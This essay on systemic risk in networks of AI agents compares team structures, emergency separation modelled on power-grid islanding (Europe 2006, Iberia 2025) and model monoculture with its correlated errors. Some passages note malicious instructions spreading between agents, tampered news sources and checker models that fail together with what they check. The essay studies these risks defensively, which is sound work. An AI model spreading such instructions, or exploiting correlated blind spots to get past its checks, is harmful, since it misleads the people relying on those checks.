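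Results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, centralised teams scored 80.8% higher than single agents, because one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third assessed operations. In a planning game based on Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe and placed the stone. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although both steps were trivial. Decentralised teams scored 9.2% higher than single agents in web research, all teams did slightly worse in software engineering, and teams made little difference in office tasks. Teams generally stopped helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. Current models complete many more tasks alone than those of 2025, so teams may now help with a narrower range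 of work.

Kim and colleagues also tested three somewhat newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on web research. Communication still helped, as centralised and decentralised teams both beat independent ones with each model. The finding that independent teams do worse than a single agent held clearly only for GPT-5.2.

Work from 2026 gives this picture only partial support. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives the value of a checking hub mathematically. If n agents each make an error with probability p, and the hub catches a fraction d of the errors, the chance that at least one error survives is

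1 − (1 − p × (1 − d))ⁿ

If ten agents each have a 5% error rate, the final result is wrong 40% of the time without a hub. A hub that catches four errors in five reduces this to just under 10%. The paper wrongly compares its theorem with the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 from Kim and colleagues. Under the theorem, a team of n independent agents is at most n times as likely to fail as one agent. Their independent teams had three members, so the factor of 17.2 must measure something else.

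*From Spark to Fire* (2026) is less favourable to dense connection. It treats an error like an infection, which each link passes on at rate β and each agent drops at rate δ. An early error grows if

β × ρ > δ

where ρ measures how densely the agents are connected (technically, it is the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of links). For ten agents, ρ is 1 if they work in pairs, 3 if one hub serves the other nine, and 9 if everyone talks to everyone. At β = 0.05, agents in pairs contain the error if they drop it at a rate above 0.05, but fully connected agents need a rate above 0.45. In the paper's experiments, errors spread quickly through highly connected or hub-based teams and more slowly through decentralised ones.

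A hub was an advantage in one study and a risk in the other, probably because Kim and colleagues' orchestrators checked what they received, while errors spread easily from a hub that only forwards messages. The formula also keeps δ constant however many links an agent has. If some of those links lead to agents that can spot the error, δ should rise with the number of links too, and dense connection may do less harm than the formula suggests.

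### Specialists across the whole network

Adam Smith argued in 1776 that the extent of the market limits the division of labour. A city has enough customers to support a full-time clockmaker, unlike a village. Suppose one agent in a thousand can handle the customs rules for live shellfish. A module of a hundred agents has about a 10% chance of containing such a specialist, while a network of 10,000 is almost certain to have one. An exporter's agent that cannot reach a specialist must do the work itself, probably more slowly and with more mistakes.

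The principle is sound, but nobody has measured how much of an agent economy's output depends on it. Reid and colleagues found short delegation chains, which suggests that firms make little use of it so far. Kim and colleagues' experiments are only a partial guide, because their agents worked on different parts of a task but usually had the same model and tools. Still, the experiments show that dividing work helps only when the parts can be done separately.

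Close cooperation also quickly requires more reasoning. Single agents needed about 7 turns of reasoning per task and centralised teams about 28, and Kim and colleagues project from the trend that a team of ten would need about 157. A market can avoid most of this extra reasoning, because a buyer needs only a specialist's price and result. But supporters of compartments can argue that if a short order and a reply are enough, a narrow, guarded link could provide much of the benefit, as long as agents can still find the specialist.

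### When the neighbours fail too

Connected systems can help each other only if some of them remain unharmed. FERC and NERC recommended that ERCOT study additional links to other grids, and that the study account for extreme conditions on both sides at once. Agents may be hit simultaneously more often than power grids, because a model update can reach customers on every continent in one night, while a cold front covers a limited area.

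Supporters can reply that compartments would not stop such an update either, and that a wider network is more likely to include agents on a different model. Operators can also keep reserves of a different kind, such as the previous version of the model or staff who know how to do the work. In the case of the misread dates, the previous week's version would have worked as a spare. But if most agents depend on two or three models, agents on the unaffected models may receive far more requests than they can handle, and the overload could spread the failure to them.

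Corrections have a similar weakness. An orchestrator that runs on the faulty model will misread the same dates and approve the bookings, so d in the formula falls to zero for this error. A human supervisor may even become more confident when several agents agree on the wrong day. Checking can still help when agents share a model. In the main experiments of Kim and colleagues, each team used one model throughout, and teams whose agents communicated made fewer errors than teams whose agents worked independently, presumably because many errors vary from one attempt to the next. The experiments did not isolate errors that every copy of a model makes in the same way.

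Using a different model as the checker, the obvious remedy, may reduce performance. When Kim and colleagues mixed models in centralised teams, accuracy in web research averaged 12.6 percentage points lower than in teams using only the stronger model. Most of the mixed teams combined a strong model with a weak one, which could explain the loss. But the team that paired leading models from Google and OpenAI did worst, scoring 20 points below its comparison team.

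Many errors are better caught by checking against something other than a language model. A clinic's calendar can reject a booking for a day the clinic is closed, and comparing an invoice with the list of orders can show that it is false, whichever model the agents use. These checks need links to the calendar and the orders, so even a designer who prefers compartments has a reason to keep those links open.

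## The case for separating only in an emergency

Supporters of emergency separation want to keep the links between agents open for checks during normal operation and cut them if a failure starts to spread. Power grids work this way. Regions share electricity all year, and automatic switches disconnect the lines between them if a cascade starts.

Separating only in an emergency means that the economy loses no output to missing links on ordinary days, and neighbours can help one another until the separation and again soon afterwards. Texas had very little such help in 2021. But the approach depends on making the cut in time and in the right place.

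### Splitting a grid on purpose

Engineers call the deliberate splitting of a power grid controlled islanding. Goubko and Ginz (2017), in *Improved Spectral Clustering for Multi-Objective Controlled Islanding of Power Grid*, describe it as a last resort against cascades, voltage collapse and power swings that do not die down. The first step is to detect that generators are losing synchronism. All the generators in an alternating-current grid turn in step, in Europe at 50 cycles per second. A large disturbance makes some of them speed up and others slow down. If they drift too far apart, power surges between them and protective devices begin to disconnect equipment. There is little time to prevent this. In one simulation that Goubko and Ginz cite, some generators fell out of step within five seconds of the first fault.

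The next task is to find groups of generators that speed up and slow down together because they have strong electrical ties. Such a group has a good chance of staying synchronized as an island. An island that contains two groups whose speeds swing against each other may split again.

Then someone, or more likely a program, has to choose which lines to cut. A good cut leaves each island with about as much generation as demand, since an island with too little generation must disconnect customers. It also interrupts as little power as possible, because the flow on an opened line drops to zero at once, and the shock can destabilize even an island whose generation matches its demand. These aims can conflict. Suppose one possible cut opens a single line that carries 60 megawatts (MW) into an island, leaving it 60 MW short. Another cut opens two lines, one carrying 150 MW in and the other 130 MW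 out, which leaves a shortage of only 20 MW but interrupts 280 MW of flow.

Even a small grid has far too many possible cuts to test one by one. Goubko and Ginz therefore use a fast approximate method to divide the grid into more clusters than they need, then an exact method to merge the clusters into the desired number of islands. They tested this on model grids with up to 9,241 nodes. Like most work on the subject, their approach scores the cuts by indirect signs of stability and does not simulate whether the islands would survive.

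Once the lines are open, an island that is short of power sheds load, disconnecting some customers to keep the rest supplied. Finally, to reconnect two islands, engineers must bring them to nearly the same frequency and voltage and wait until their cycles line up before closing the first line between them.

### Why a badly balanced island fails

Spinning generators store energy in their motion. When demand exceeds generation, the difference comes out of this store and the machines slow down. The frequency f at first changes at the rate

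df/dt = f × (G − D) ÷ 2E

where G is generation, D is demand and E is the stored energy. In November 2006, western Europe suddenly lost imports worth about 5% of its demand, and its frequency fell by up to 0.15 hertz per second. An island with as much stored energy for its size but a 25% shortage would lose frequency about five times as fast. Within three or four seconds it would reach 47.5 hertz, the level below which European power stations do not have to stay connected. Any station that leaves makes the shortage worse, and the next one leaves sooner. Too much generation is also dangerous, because the machines speed up until they disconnect to protect themselves.

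Grid operators who have some warning can balance supply and demand within each island before separating them. *Proactive Islanding of the Power Grid to Mitigate High-Impact Low-Frequency Events* (Biswas, Bernabeu and Picarelli, 2019) describes how PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, could do this before an expected attack or solar storm. Operators first adjust the output of power stations until little power flows between the future islands, then open the lines connecting them. In simulations of a summer peak, splitting the grid into two islands required shifting about 3,000 MW of generation in a system with 163,600 MW of demand, and no customer lost power. The simulations covered only the settled islands, not the switching itself, which is riskier.

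Biswas and colleagues also found that the best boundaries moved with the seasons, and that cutting was worse in some seasons than in others. At the summer peak, before a split into three islands, the lines to be cut carried 11% as much power as the lines inside the islands. On a spring day with low demand, they carried 25% as much. When demand is low, operators can leave expensive power stations off and bring in cheap power from farther away. An emergency cut therefore disrupts a network more when the network makes better use of its links in normal times. Similarly, agents would presumably become harder to separate as they found better partners in distant groups.

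### The European split of 4 November 2006

*Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, by UCTE, the association that then coordinated the grids of continental Europe, describes an accidental split of the interconnected network. That evening E.ON Netz, a German grid operator, switched off a double high-voltage line so that a new cruise ship could pass down the river Ems. It had brought the operation forward by three hours and told neighbouring operators late. Its staff judged from experience, without calculating it, that the grid could still withstand the loss of any one further element.

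The power moved to other lines and brought one of them close to its limit. The neighbouring operator's protection would trip that line at 2,100 amperes. E.ON Netz had set the protection at its own end to 3,000 amperes and, by its own account, did not have the lower figure in mind. At 22:10 its staff joined two parts of a substation, expecting this to reduce the current by about 80 amperes. The current instead rose by 67 amperes, and the line tripped. Other lines then tripped, and about fifteen seconds later the grid had split into three islands.

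| | West | North-East | South-East |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation just before the split | 182,700 MW | 62,300 MW | 29,100 MW |
| Imbalance after the split | 8,940 MW short | over 10,000 MW too much | about 770 MW short |
| Most extreme frequency | about 49.0 Hz | about 51.4 Hz | about 49.8 Hz |
| Main automatic response | cut about 17,000 MW of demand | about 6,200 MW of wind power disconnected | no customers cut off |

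The West had to shed almost twice as much demand as it had lost in imports because the low frequency had caused another 10,900 MW of generation to disconnect. Most of this came from small wind and heat-and-power plants that were not required to stay connected during such a drop. More than 15 million households lost power.

In the North-East, the loss of wind power at first brought the frequency down to a safer level. But within minutes the turbines began to reconnect automatically, although the island already had too much power. Conventional power stations in Poland and the Czech Republic reduced their output to compensate, so more power flowed east from Germany and overloaded lines and transformers by 20% to 40%. The island was in danger of splitting again until engineers rejoined it to the West at 22:47. Operators, who could see only part of the grid, failed several times before they reconnected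 all three islands 38 minutes after the split.

Each line's protection acted on local measurements and nobody had chosen the boundaries, so this was not controlled islanding. The split also created the West's shortage. The North-East had roughly as much spare power as the West lacked, and until 22:10 the lines had carried that surplus west. According to UCTE, the speed of the separation protected equipment from the mechanical forces that arise when generators run out of step. Load shedding and extra generation then prevented a Europe-wide blackout. The South-East avoided cutting off any customers mainly because its supply happened to nearly match its demand. The case is good evidence that islands need this balance, but much weaker evidence that splitting a grid helps.

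### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The separation of the Spanish and French grids in 2025 followed a plan. The French grid operator RTE has relays that open the lines across the Pyrenees when the two sides lose synchronism. RTE's *Foire aux questions* (2026) compares these relays to a drawbridge.

The trouble began with rising voltage. Shortly after noon, operators calmed two episodes of power swings, partly by reducing Spain's exports to France. Lines then carried less power, which raises voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants helped hold voltage down, but only in proportion to the power they produced. When such a plant reduced its output or tripped, voltage rose further and tripped others. The main steps come from the briefing on the official investigation, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). ENTSO-E is the association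 of European grid operators that succeeded UCTE.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants near Granada disconnect (355 MW) |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five Spanish provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are open |
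| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the blackout is complete |

The blackout came only 27 seconds after the first large loss of generation. Automatic load shedding started as planned but could not stop the collapse. Load shedding is designed to correct a shortage of power, but here excessive voltage was driving generators off the grid, and disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage because it lightens the load on the lines. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) reports that, in the investigators' simulations, more spinning machinery would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of the European grid either.

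The separation was also briefly incomplete. Operators had set the direct-current link to export a constant 1,000 MW to France, and it kept exporting power that the new island badly needed for more than two seconds after the other lines had opened. By then the island's generators were failing so quickly that the exports probably made no difference to the outcome.

The effects north of Spain were small. France lost about 7 MW of demand, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025). A few power stations in the south-west stopped, including a nuclear reactor at Golfech, and the automatic power cuts there lasted less than twenty minutes. There were no significant effects in the rest of Europe. RTE credits its relays with keeping the blackout out of France and the countries beyond. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

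The separation did not prevent a blackout south of the border, where more than 50 million people lost power, some for up to 16 hours. Portugal had lost no generators until 12:33:18, but it was on the same side of the cut as the failing Spanish plants, so it lost power too. An emergency cut like this gives up one side to save the other, and the location of the switches determines which parts keep running.

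The outcome also depends on the condition of the island. In July 2021 a fault in France cut the connection across the same border while Spain was importing 2,500 MW (Red Eléctrica, *Electricity supply restored in those areas of Spain affected by an incident*, 2021). Frequency fell, automatic load shedding disconnected some customers, and the rest of the system kept running. Iberia could survive a sudden shortage alone when its own power stations were sound, but not in 2025, when they were disconnecting one after another.

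The links that had disconnected to protect France helped restore power after the blackout. RTE re-energised a line to Spain at 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse, and Morocco's link followed at 13:04. RTE raised its exports from 500 to 1,500 MW during the afternoon and to 2,000 MW from 18:00. Spanish engineers tried to restart several regions from local power stations, but the attempts failed in Galicia, Andalusia and elsewhere, and power had to come from neighbouring areas. Portugal began restoring its grid with two of its own power stations and received power from Spain from 18:36. Its grid was fully restored shortly after midnight, and Spain's at about four in the morning.

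Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, called the connection with France crucial to the recovery and argued for strengthening it. But Damian Cortinas, chair of ENTSO-E's board, said that twice the capacity would neither have prevented the blackout nor sped up the recovery, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says* (2025). Both may be right, because Spain needed a working line to a functioning grid, but engineers had to restore customers in small steps that more capacity would not have shortened much.

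### Confining failures without a split

Some engineers look for ways to contain failures without splitting the grid. Zocca, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *A Spectral Representation of Power Systems with Applications to Adaptive Grid Partitioning*, use bridges for this. A bridge is a line whose removal would split the network in two. Bridge-blocks are the parts that remain when every bridge is removed.

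Suppose block A generates 20 MW more than it uses, and block B uses 20 MW more than it generates. The bridge between them carries 20 MW. If a line inside A fails, power inside A takes other routes, but A's surplus is still 20 MW, so the flow over the bridge stays the same and B is unaffected. If two lines connected the blocks instead, they might carry 12 and 8 MW before the failure and 15 and 5 MW after it. The total would be the same, but the change in how much power enters B at each point could overload a line there.

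Zocca and colleagues found that almost all of the standard test grids they examined consist of one giant block, so a line failure can affect flows nearly everywhere. They propose identifying modules with a weighted version of the modularity measure, then switching off lines until only bridges join the modules, choosing the lines whose loss causes the least congestion elsewhere. Nobody has to shed load, since the blocks can still exchange power. But no bridge has a backup, so if one fails, its two sides become islands whether or not supply matches demand on each side.

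*Network isolators inhibit failure spreading in complex networks* (Kaiser, Latora and Witthaut, 2021) reaches a similar result by adding lines. In a simplified model of a grid, the flow on a line is its strength multiplied by the difference between two numbers, called phase angles, at its ends. In a small example, two stations on the edge of module A face two stations on the edge of module B, with one line of strength 1 between each facing pair. The stations in A have angles of 10 and 6, and those in B both have angles of 2, so the stations in B receive 8 and 4 units. If a line fails inside A and the angles there change to 12 and 4, the stations in B receive 10 and 2 units instead, which means the disturbance has crossed the boundary.

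If two diagonal lines of strength 1 also join the stations, then for the same angles each station in B receives (10 − 2) + (6 − 2) = 12 units before the failure and (12 − 2) + (4 − 2) = 12 units after it. Only the average angle in A now affects the stations in B, and it has stayed at 8. If the average moved, all the angles in B would move by the same amount, so flows inside B would still not change. Four such lines form a network isolator when the product of the two straight lines' strengths equals the product of the two diagonals' strengths. Larger isolators follow the same rule of proportion.

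Adding the right links can therefore contain a disturbance as well as removing links can, which complicates the choice between more links and fewer. But both designs only confine changes in flow after a line fails, and only if supply and demand stay the same in each part, so they would not have stopped the Iberian cascade, in which generators failed. An isolator also no longer blocks these changes completely if one of its own lines trips.

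Workload is probably the closest parallel to power among agents. When an agent fails, its requests move to others and may overload them, much as power does when a line trips. A fixed quota of requests between two groups would act like a bridge, since a failure inside one group could not send a large amount of extra work to the other. But neither a bridge nor an isolator would stop a false invoice, because it does not have to balance with anything and an agent that passes it on still has a copy.

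### The race between detection and spread

Emergency separation can protect the agents outside a group only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to disconnect < time for the failure to leave the group

Even after a failure has escaped, an early cut helps more than a late one. If the number of affected agents doubles every τ minutes, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/τ) before a cut at T minutes, so a delay of ten doubling times turns one misled agent into about a thousand.

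Software can disconnect an agent in a fraction of a second by refusing its messages or canceling its access to a payment service. A human decision takes minutes at best, which can be too slow. As with the relays in the Pyrenees, people could save that time by deciding in advance where to cut and under what conditions, and having a device at the boundary act on what it measures. For agents, such a device could cut a link when payments across it exceed a set number per minute, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a steep fall in prices.

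Failures are harder to detect among agents than in grids. Any power station can detect a shortage hundreds of kilometres away by measuring a single number, the grid's frequency, but agents have no comparable signal. A sudden rise in payments would stand out, but agents that misread dates send the usual number of bookings in the usual format, and no one may notice the error until patients arrive on the wrong day. The Iberian load-shedding scheme also shows that an automatic defence can work exactly as designed and still fail because the danger takes a form its designers did not plan for.

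Some cascades give warning. E.ON Netz received its first messages about overloaded lines 31 minutes before the split, which was enough time for people to act if they had understood the messages. Similarly, an operator of an agent marketplace who learns that a new malicious instruction is circulating could close links before any local agent obeys it. Such early cuts will often prove unnecessary.

### Groups of agents that can run alone

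By analogy with a power grid, a group of agents is balanced if it can perform the tasks its own members and users request while disconnected from other groups. Nobody appears to have tested such groups, so the requirements below are inferences from power grids.

To keep working during a separation, the agents would need their own tools. If forty purchasing agents lose a payment service they shared with another group, they can place orders but not pay for them. They would also need an up-to-date copy of the records they use, since an agent without access to stock levels must stop or guess. They would need enough money to meet obligations that fall due during the separation, and a person they can reach who has the authority to decide cases that agents normally refer elsewhere. Most agents also depend on a language model that runs on a developer's servers, and if the separation cuts that connection,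 the whole group stops.

Few groups will have all of this in the right amounts, so they also need a way to shed load. An agreed order of priority could keep medical bookings running and postpone market research. A group with many sellers and few buyers may keep producing offers that nobody can accept, then flood the other groups with them when the links reopen. Agents that retry automatically after a failed connection could also rejoin the network while the operators are still trying to keep it apart, much as the wind turbines reconnected automatically in 2006.

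Owners can find many of these gaps by deliberately disconnecting a group for an hour. After the Iberian blackout, the expert panel recommended realistic tests, every three years, of whether power stations can restart and run in isolation. Agents would need such tests more often because their links change much faster than power lines do, so a boundary that produced balanced groups in March may no longer do so in April.

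### False alarms and half-finished transactions

An alarm that never fires by mistake would probably be too insensitive to fire in time. Let q be the chance of a false alarm on any given day and F the output that it costs. As with compartments, p is the daily chance of a real failure and S the output saved when a separation works, but now it works only in a share s of cases. Emergency separation is worth having when

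p × s × S > q × F

If each false alarm halts work for half a day, one every fifty days reduces output by an average of 1%. Permanent compartments caused the same loss in the earlier example, and they would also work against failures that no alarm detects. With one false alarm a year, the loss is less than 0.2%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the case for this design depends heavily on the quality of the alarm.

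If serious failures are rare, most alarms will be false even with a good detector, and staff may learn to override them. An attacker could also trigger the alarm when separation does the most harm, such as in the last hour before a payment deadline.

Cutting a link between agents, unlike cutting a power line, can leave a transaction half done. A software agent arranging a trip may have paid for the flight but not yet booked the hotel, or a buyer's agent may have sent the money before the seller's agent has released the goods. After the links reopen, an agent that never received a confirmation may send the same order again. Two separated groups may also have sold the same last seat, each from its own copy of the records, and someone then has to decide which sale stands.

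Software engineers have partial remedies. A trusted third party can hold the money until both sides have delivered. Offers can expire after a set time, and a unique number on each order lets the receiver recognise a duplicate. In a stricter method, every party promises that it is ready and then waits for an instruction to proceed. If the link closes before the instruction arrives, the parties may be left waiting with their money or goods reserved. It would often be better to block only new transactions and let those already under way finish, but that takes time, and any fraudulent payment already under way would finish too.

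The groups have to stay separate until their records agree and, as with a failed compartment, until someone has found the fault. Separation gives people time to trace a malicious message, but it comes too late to contain a faulty model update that has already reached every group.

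## The case for removing shared causes

Supporters of the fourth approach want to stop a faulty model update from reaching every group. They leave most links alone and change what the agents have in common. If the clinics, hauliers and law firms whose agents misread dates had divided those agents evenly among three unrelated models, the update would have affected a third of their calendars instead of all of them.

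Supporters of removing shared causes disagree about which shared feature does the most harm. Some want agents to run on different models. Others worry more about shared rules, because agents on different models can still cause a crisis if they all respond to bad news in the same way at the same time.

### The monoculture argument

Farmers who plant one variety of a crop in every field can lose the whole harvest to a single disease. Computer scientists borrowed the word "monoculture" for the same danger in software. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modeled the idea mathematically in 2021. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), they showed that society can be worse off when many firms adopt the same algorithm, even if it is better than any alternative each firm has, because the firms then make the same errors.

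Suppose three firms assess a qualified applicant who needs only one job. If each firm has its own method and wrongly rejects 20% of qualified people, independently of the others, all three reject the same person only 0.8% of the time. If they switch to a shared algorithm that wrongly rejects 10%, each firm makes better decisions, but one qualified applicant in ten gets no job.

In 2022 Rishi Bommasani and others found signs of this pattern in practice when separately deployed models gave the same people the same result. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) connects their work to the hypothesis that people are more likely to be rejected everywhere when models share components, such as training data or a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that other companies adapt).

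Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue similarly in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the mistakes of copied agents do not cancel out as independent mistakes would. In a large market, prices stay roughly right even if shopping agents sometimes buy the wrong thing, as long as their mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But if the agents all favour the same marketplace, prices may stop reflecting what people want. Hadfield and Koh's example of correlated mistakes, the flash crash of 2010, fits copied agents only loosely, because it involved trading algorithms that behaved similarly rather than copies of a single agent.

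A monoculture can also be hard to see. An insurer may buy from several software vendors that all build on one foundation model, and *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns that this does not diversify the risk from the shared model. Even a correct change to the model could lead several insurers to reduce their flood cover in the same region at once. Insurers with different portfolios and calculations may still respond differently to the same error. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes 21 agents that each build an investment portfolio by a different method. If they all use the same language model, their apparent variety may amount to a "single hidden bet". The paper recommends using several language models and including conventional programs that do not use one.

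Hedden and Raghavan (2026) have since concluded, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, that the most common objections to monoculture fail and that the others are not decisive. They doubt, for example, that monoculture makes the same people more likely to be rejected everywhere. But they focus on how algorithms treat individuals in areas such as hiring and lending. In an agent economy, the main danger is that many failures happen on the same day and exhaust any shared spares, even if the average number of failures is no higher.

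### Different models, same mistakes

Buying from several companies would solve the problem if their models made independent errors. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that they do not.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a standard collection of tests. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models that picked at random from the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Pairs from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often than other pairs, and more accurate models agreed more often than less accurate ones. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, though the sample of 46 questions was too small to rule out chance.

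Shared errors matter most when one model checks another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, this happens with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families. Using simple classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activity, they found an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. Yet the two models in a pair both accepted a false claim almost as often when they came from different families (8.9%) as when they came from the same family (9.8%). With a second type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse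 than pairs from the same family.

The formula shows why a different family helps so little. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. At a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8%, and at 0.26 it is 8.2%. If the checker from the other family is slightly worse and accepts 25% of false claims, the figure rises from 8.2% to 9.5%, which erases almost all of the gain. A firm choosing a checker may therefore do well to consider accuracy before family.

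Agents' actions show similar correlations. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading situations. They removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value, then compared the remainders. The remainders were more alike in pairs of more capable models, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. The comparison covers only 21 pairs, but it agrees with the HELM result that better models make more similar errors.

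Agents may also fail to make different choices when they need to. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* cites experiments by Ballestero and others in which language models kept making similar choices even when the payoffs rewarded different ones, whereas people learned to vary theirs. Delivery agents with this habit might all take the same detour when the motorway closes.

Two good models can both fail on a very hard question without sharing a flaw. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that every claim of excess agreement depends on the baseline, models and questions the researcher chooses. The exact correlations above are therefore less certain than the general finding that different companies' models often fail together.

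### Counting independent agents

A single number can express how much correlated errors reduce the variety in a population of agents. Suppose N agents each make an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ. Their average error then has variance

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] ÷ N² = σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] ÷ N

The first term adds up the agents' own variances, and the second adds what each pair has in common. If n agents were completely independent, their average error would have variance σ²/n. The two are equal when

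n = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

This n is the effective number of independent decision-makers. As N grows, n approaches 1/ρ, so a million agents with an average correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about two independent ones.

| Average correlation | 10 agents count as | 100 agents count as | A million agents count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
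| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which most people would ignore between two agents, limits a million agents to the variety of a hundred.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Guneet Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to panels of language models. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and their answers were checked against the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent models. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent models would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. A majority of independent judges with the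 same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

Using models from different companies did not help much here either. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies, and a panel with only the best model from each family counted as 1.9 independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Guneet Kohli estimates that ten human judges would count as four to six on the same kind of task. Item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only a small part of the models' shortfall. But the models were already fairly old when the study appeared, and judging sentences is very different from running a business, so 2.2 is not a reliable effective number for agents in general.

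Two populations of agents can also have the same effective number for different reasons. Suppose a million agents are split evenly between two unrelated models, and agents on the same model always err together. Their average correlation is about 0.5, so their effective number is two. A million agents on a million different models also have an effective number of two if half the variation in their errors is common to all of them. Spreading the first population evenly over ten unrelated models would raise its effective number to ten, but adding more models of the same kind to the second would not help.

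### A simulated market of AI advisers

In real populations, many agents probably run on the same few models, and even agents on different models probably tend to make the same mistakes. They often also share rules. Saurabh Kohli (2026) built a simulated stock market in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* to find out which of these three shared causes does the most damage. Its agents manage savings for individual clients, who talk to them through an app.

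The market contains 20 large American companies. To create realistic price movements, Kohli drew blocks of about 20 days at random from 33 years of actual share returns. Each agent goes through the same steps:

- It forms a view of which shares will do well. Part of this view is common to all providers' models, part comes from the agent's own provider, and part is personal to the client.
- It adjusts the client's portfolio slightly towards the shares it prefers.
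- It checks the client's risk every day. Half the agents reduce their shareholdings when prices become more volatile. Three in ten halve them when the client has lost 15% from the portfolio's highest value.
- It trades at once. Clients also talk to their agents more often after large price movements, which leads to more trading on those days.

The agents' trades then move prices, and the new prices enter the next day's risk checks.

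Kohli took the providers' market shares from figures on chatbot use in September 2026, when the largest provider had 80.5%. With these shares, two randomly chosen clients have the same provider with probability 0.66. Kohli assumed that 40% of the variation in agents' views is personal to the client. Of the rest, 48% is common to all providers, a figure taken from the study by Ross and colleagues, and 52% is specific to each provider. The average correlation is therefore

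ρ = 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49

and the agents count as 2.0, however many clients they serve. With an unlimited number of equally large providers, the last term would disappear and they would still count as only 3.5.

### One bad provider

Kohli first tested what happens when a provider's agents become wrongly pessimistic for five days, as they might if an attacker tampered with their news source. Share prices fell by up to 1.05% when the fault affected the largest provider, which had about 80% of the agents, but by 0.19% when it affected one of ten equally large providers. A failure at one provider is therefore much more harmful when most agents depend on that provider.

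Diversity did not help when the same false news reached every provider, because choosing different models did not remove the shared source of information. In that case, prices fell by 122 basis points with today's market shares and by 128 with ten equal providers.

### Selling at the same moment

The second danger is market-wide liquidation, in which agents sell shares of all kinds at once. Kohli measured the five-day fall caused by the agents' own trades and reported the level exceeded in only the worst 1% of periods. That level was 62 basis points when agents managed 1% of the market, 141 at 5%, and 216 at 15%.

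Investors had already seen such selling in October 1987. Portfolio insurance was a method for limiting losses by automatically selling as prices fell. According to Kohli, its formulas covered $60–90 billion of shares, and a handful of institutions did much of the selling in the crash. Each sale could lower prices and so trigger the next. If every 1% fall triggers sales that lower prices by a further κ%, an initial fall of 1% grows to

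1 + κ + κ² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − κ) per cent

as long as κ is below 1. At κ = 0.5 the fall doubles, and at κ = 0.8 it becomes five times as large. The institutions did not need identical computers or a common view of the economy for this to happen. It was enough that they all sold when prices fell. In Kohli's main model, these cascades limit themselves because doubling a sale less than doubles its effect on the price.

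To see which shared cause drives the selling, Kohli changed one feature at a time and kept the price movements, clients and views the same.

| Change | Effect on market-wide liquidation |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | +0.2% |
| Personal share of views raised from 40% to 80% | +6% |
| Strong random noise added to each agent's views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Different settings for each client's risk rules | −52% |
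| Limit on agents' share of daily trading when they trade heavily | −27% to −59% |
| Spread trades, different settings and a moderate limit together | −63% |

The margin of error for ten equal providers is about five percentage points either way, so provider diversity had no detectable effect. Agents acting on their views mostly move money from one share to another. If a million agents all prefer a car maker to an airline, they push the car maker's share price up and the airline's down, but the overall market hardly changes. The risk rules, by contrast, make agents sell everything at the same time.

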